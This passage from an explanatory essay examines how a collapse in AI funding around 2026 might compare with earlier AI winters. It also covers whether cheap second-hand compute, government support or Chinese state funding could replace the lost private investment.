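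Funding recovered in the early 1980s, partly because companies had begun to use expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. DARPA started a computing programme in 1983 with a planned budget of about $1 billion over ten years, but cut its AI spending sharply after 1987. Around the same time, the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for less.

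Important research continued through the second AI winter. Neural networks attracted new interest after researchers popularised a better way to train them in 1986. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits, using a design that later became central to image recognition. This work needed little compute by modern standards, and a company funded some of it.

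But that design didn't take over image recognition until 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger version on more than a million labelled images. A funding collapse might similarly leave researchers with good ideas they couldn't test at full scale for years.

The comparison with 2026 is weak in other ways. In the 1970s, most AI research depended on a few government agencies, and one official's decision could end a programme. Anthropic and OpenAI also have revenue from customers, who paid them about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier cuts followed disappointing results, but a rise in interest rates could cause a collapse even while models were still improving quickly. However, modern research may be more vulnerable to cuts in one respect, because it relies much more on expensive experiments.

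### Could anything replace the lost money?

Cheap second-hand compute would help the researchers who still had money. Bankruptcy wouldn't take many chips out of service, because running one costs far less than buying it. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same chip rented for nearly $3 an hour in August 2026, so the rent would still cover the electricity after a 90% fall.

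If a funding collapse made compute cheaper to rent, universities and small companies could do more research, and a surviving frontier developer could train a larger model than it had planned. But chipmakers would have less reason to expand their factories, and after a few years the industry would have much less compute than if the boom had continued.

Governments could keep some frontier research going, but they would struggle to replace private spending. The US government has supported companies it considers strategically important, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of AI developers, arguing that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. His argument assumes that the other developers would still have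 funding, so it doesn't apply to a collapse that affects all of them.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing grants over several years, about 5% of the capital spending that the four largest hyperscalers planned for 2026. Supporting one developer would be more realistic than replacing all of that spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly a twentieth of the US defence budget. A government worried about falling behind China might pay that much, although it would probably direct more of the research towards military and security uses.

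A general collapse could also come at a bad time for public finances. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reports that the Bank of England warned in September that borrowing costs had pushed bond yields to levels not seen since 2008. *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026) reports from the IMF's July outlook that AI investment had been cushioning the world economy against the effects of war. Governments would therefore have a strong economic reason to help, but they would have to borrow at high interest rates to do it.

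Chinese developers are partly protected if American investors lose confidence. Alibaba can fund AI with profits from its other businesses, and the Chinese government can direct state funds and banks towards AI. In early 2025, Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and China set up a national AI fund of about $8 billion. Smaller developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai are more exposed because they rely on investors to pay for their research.

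These budgets are small compared with American ones. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026. US export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so extra money from Beijing wouldn't immediately buy as much compute as the same amount would in the United States.

If American progress stalled, Chinese developers could probably match the existing frontier within months, because the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are already close behind it. After that, they would have no better American models to copy and would have to pay for large experiments themselves.
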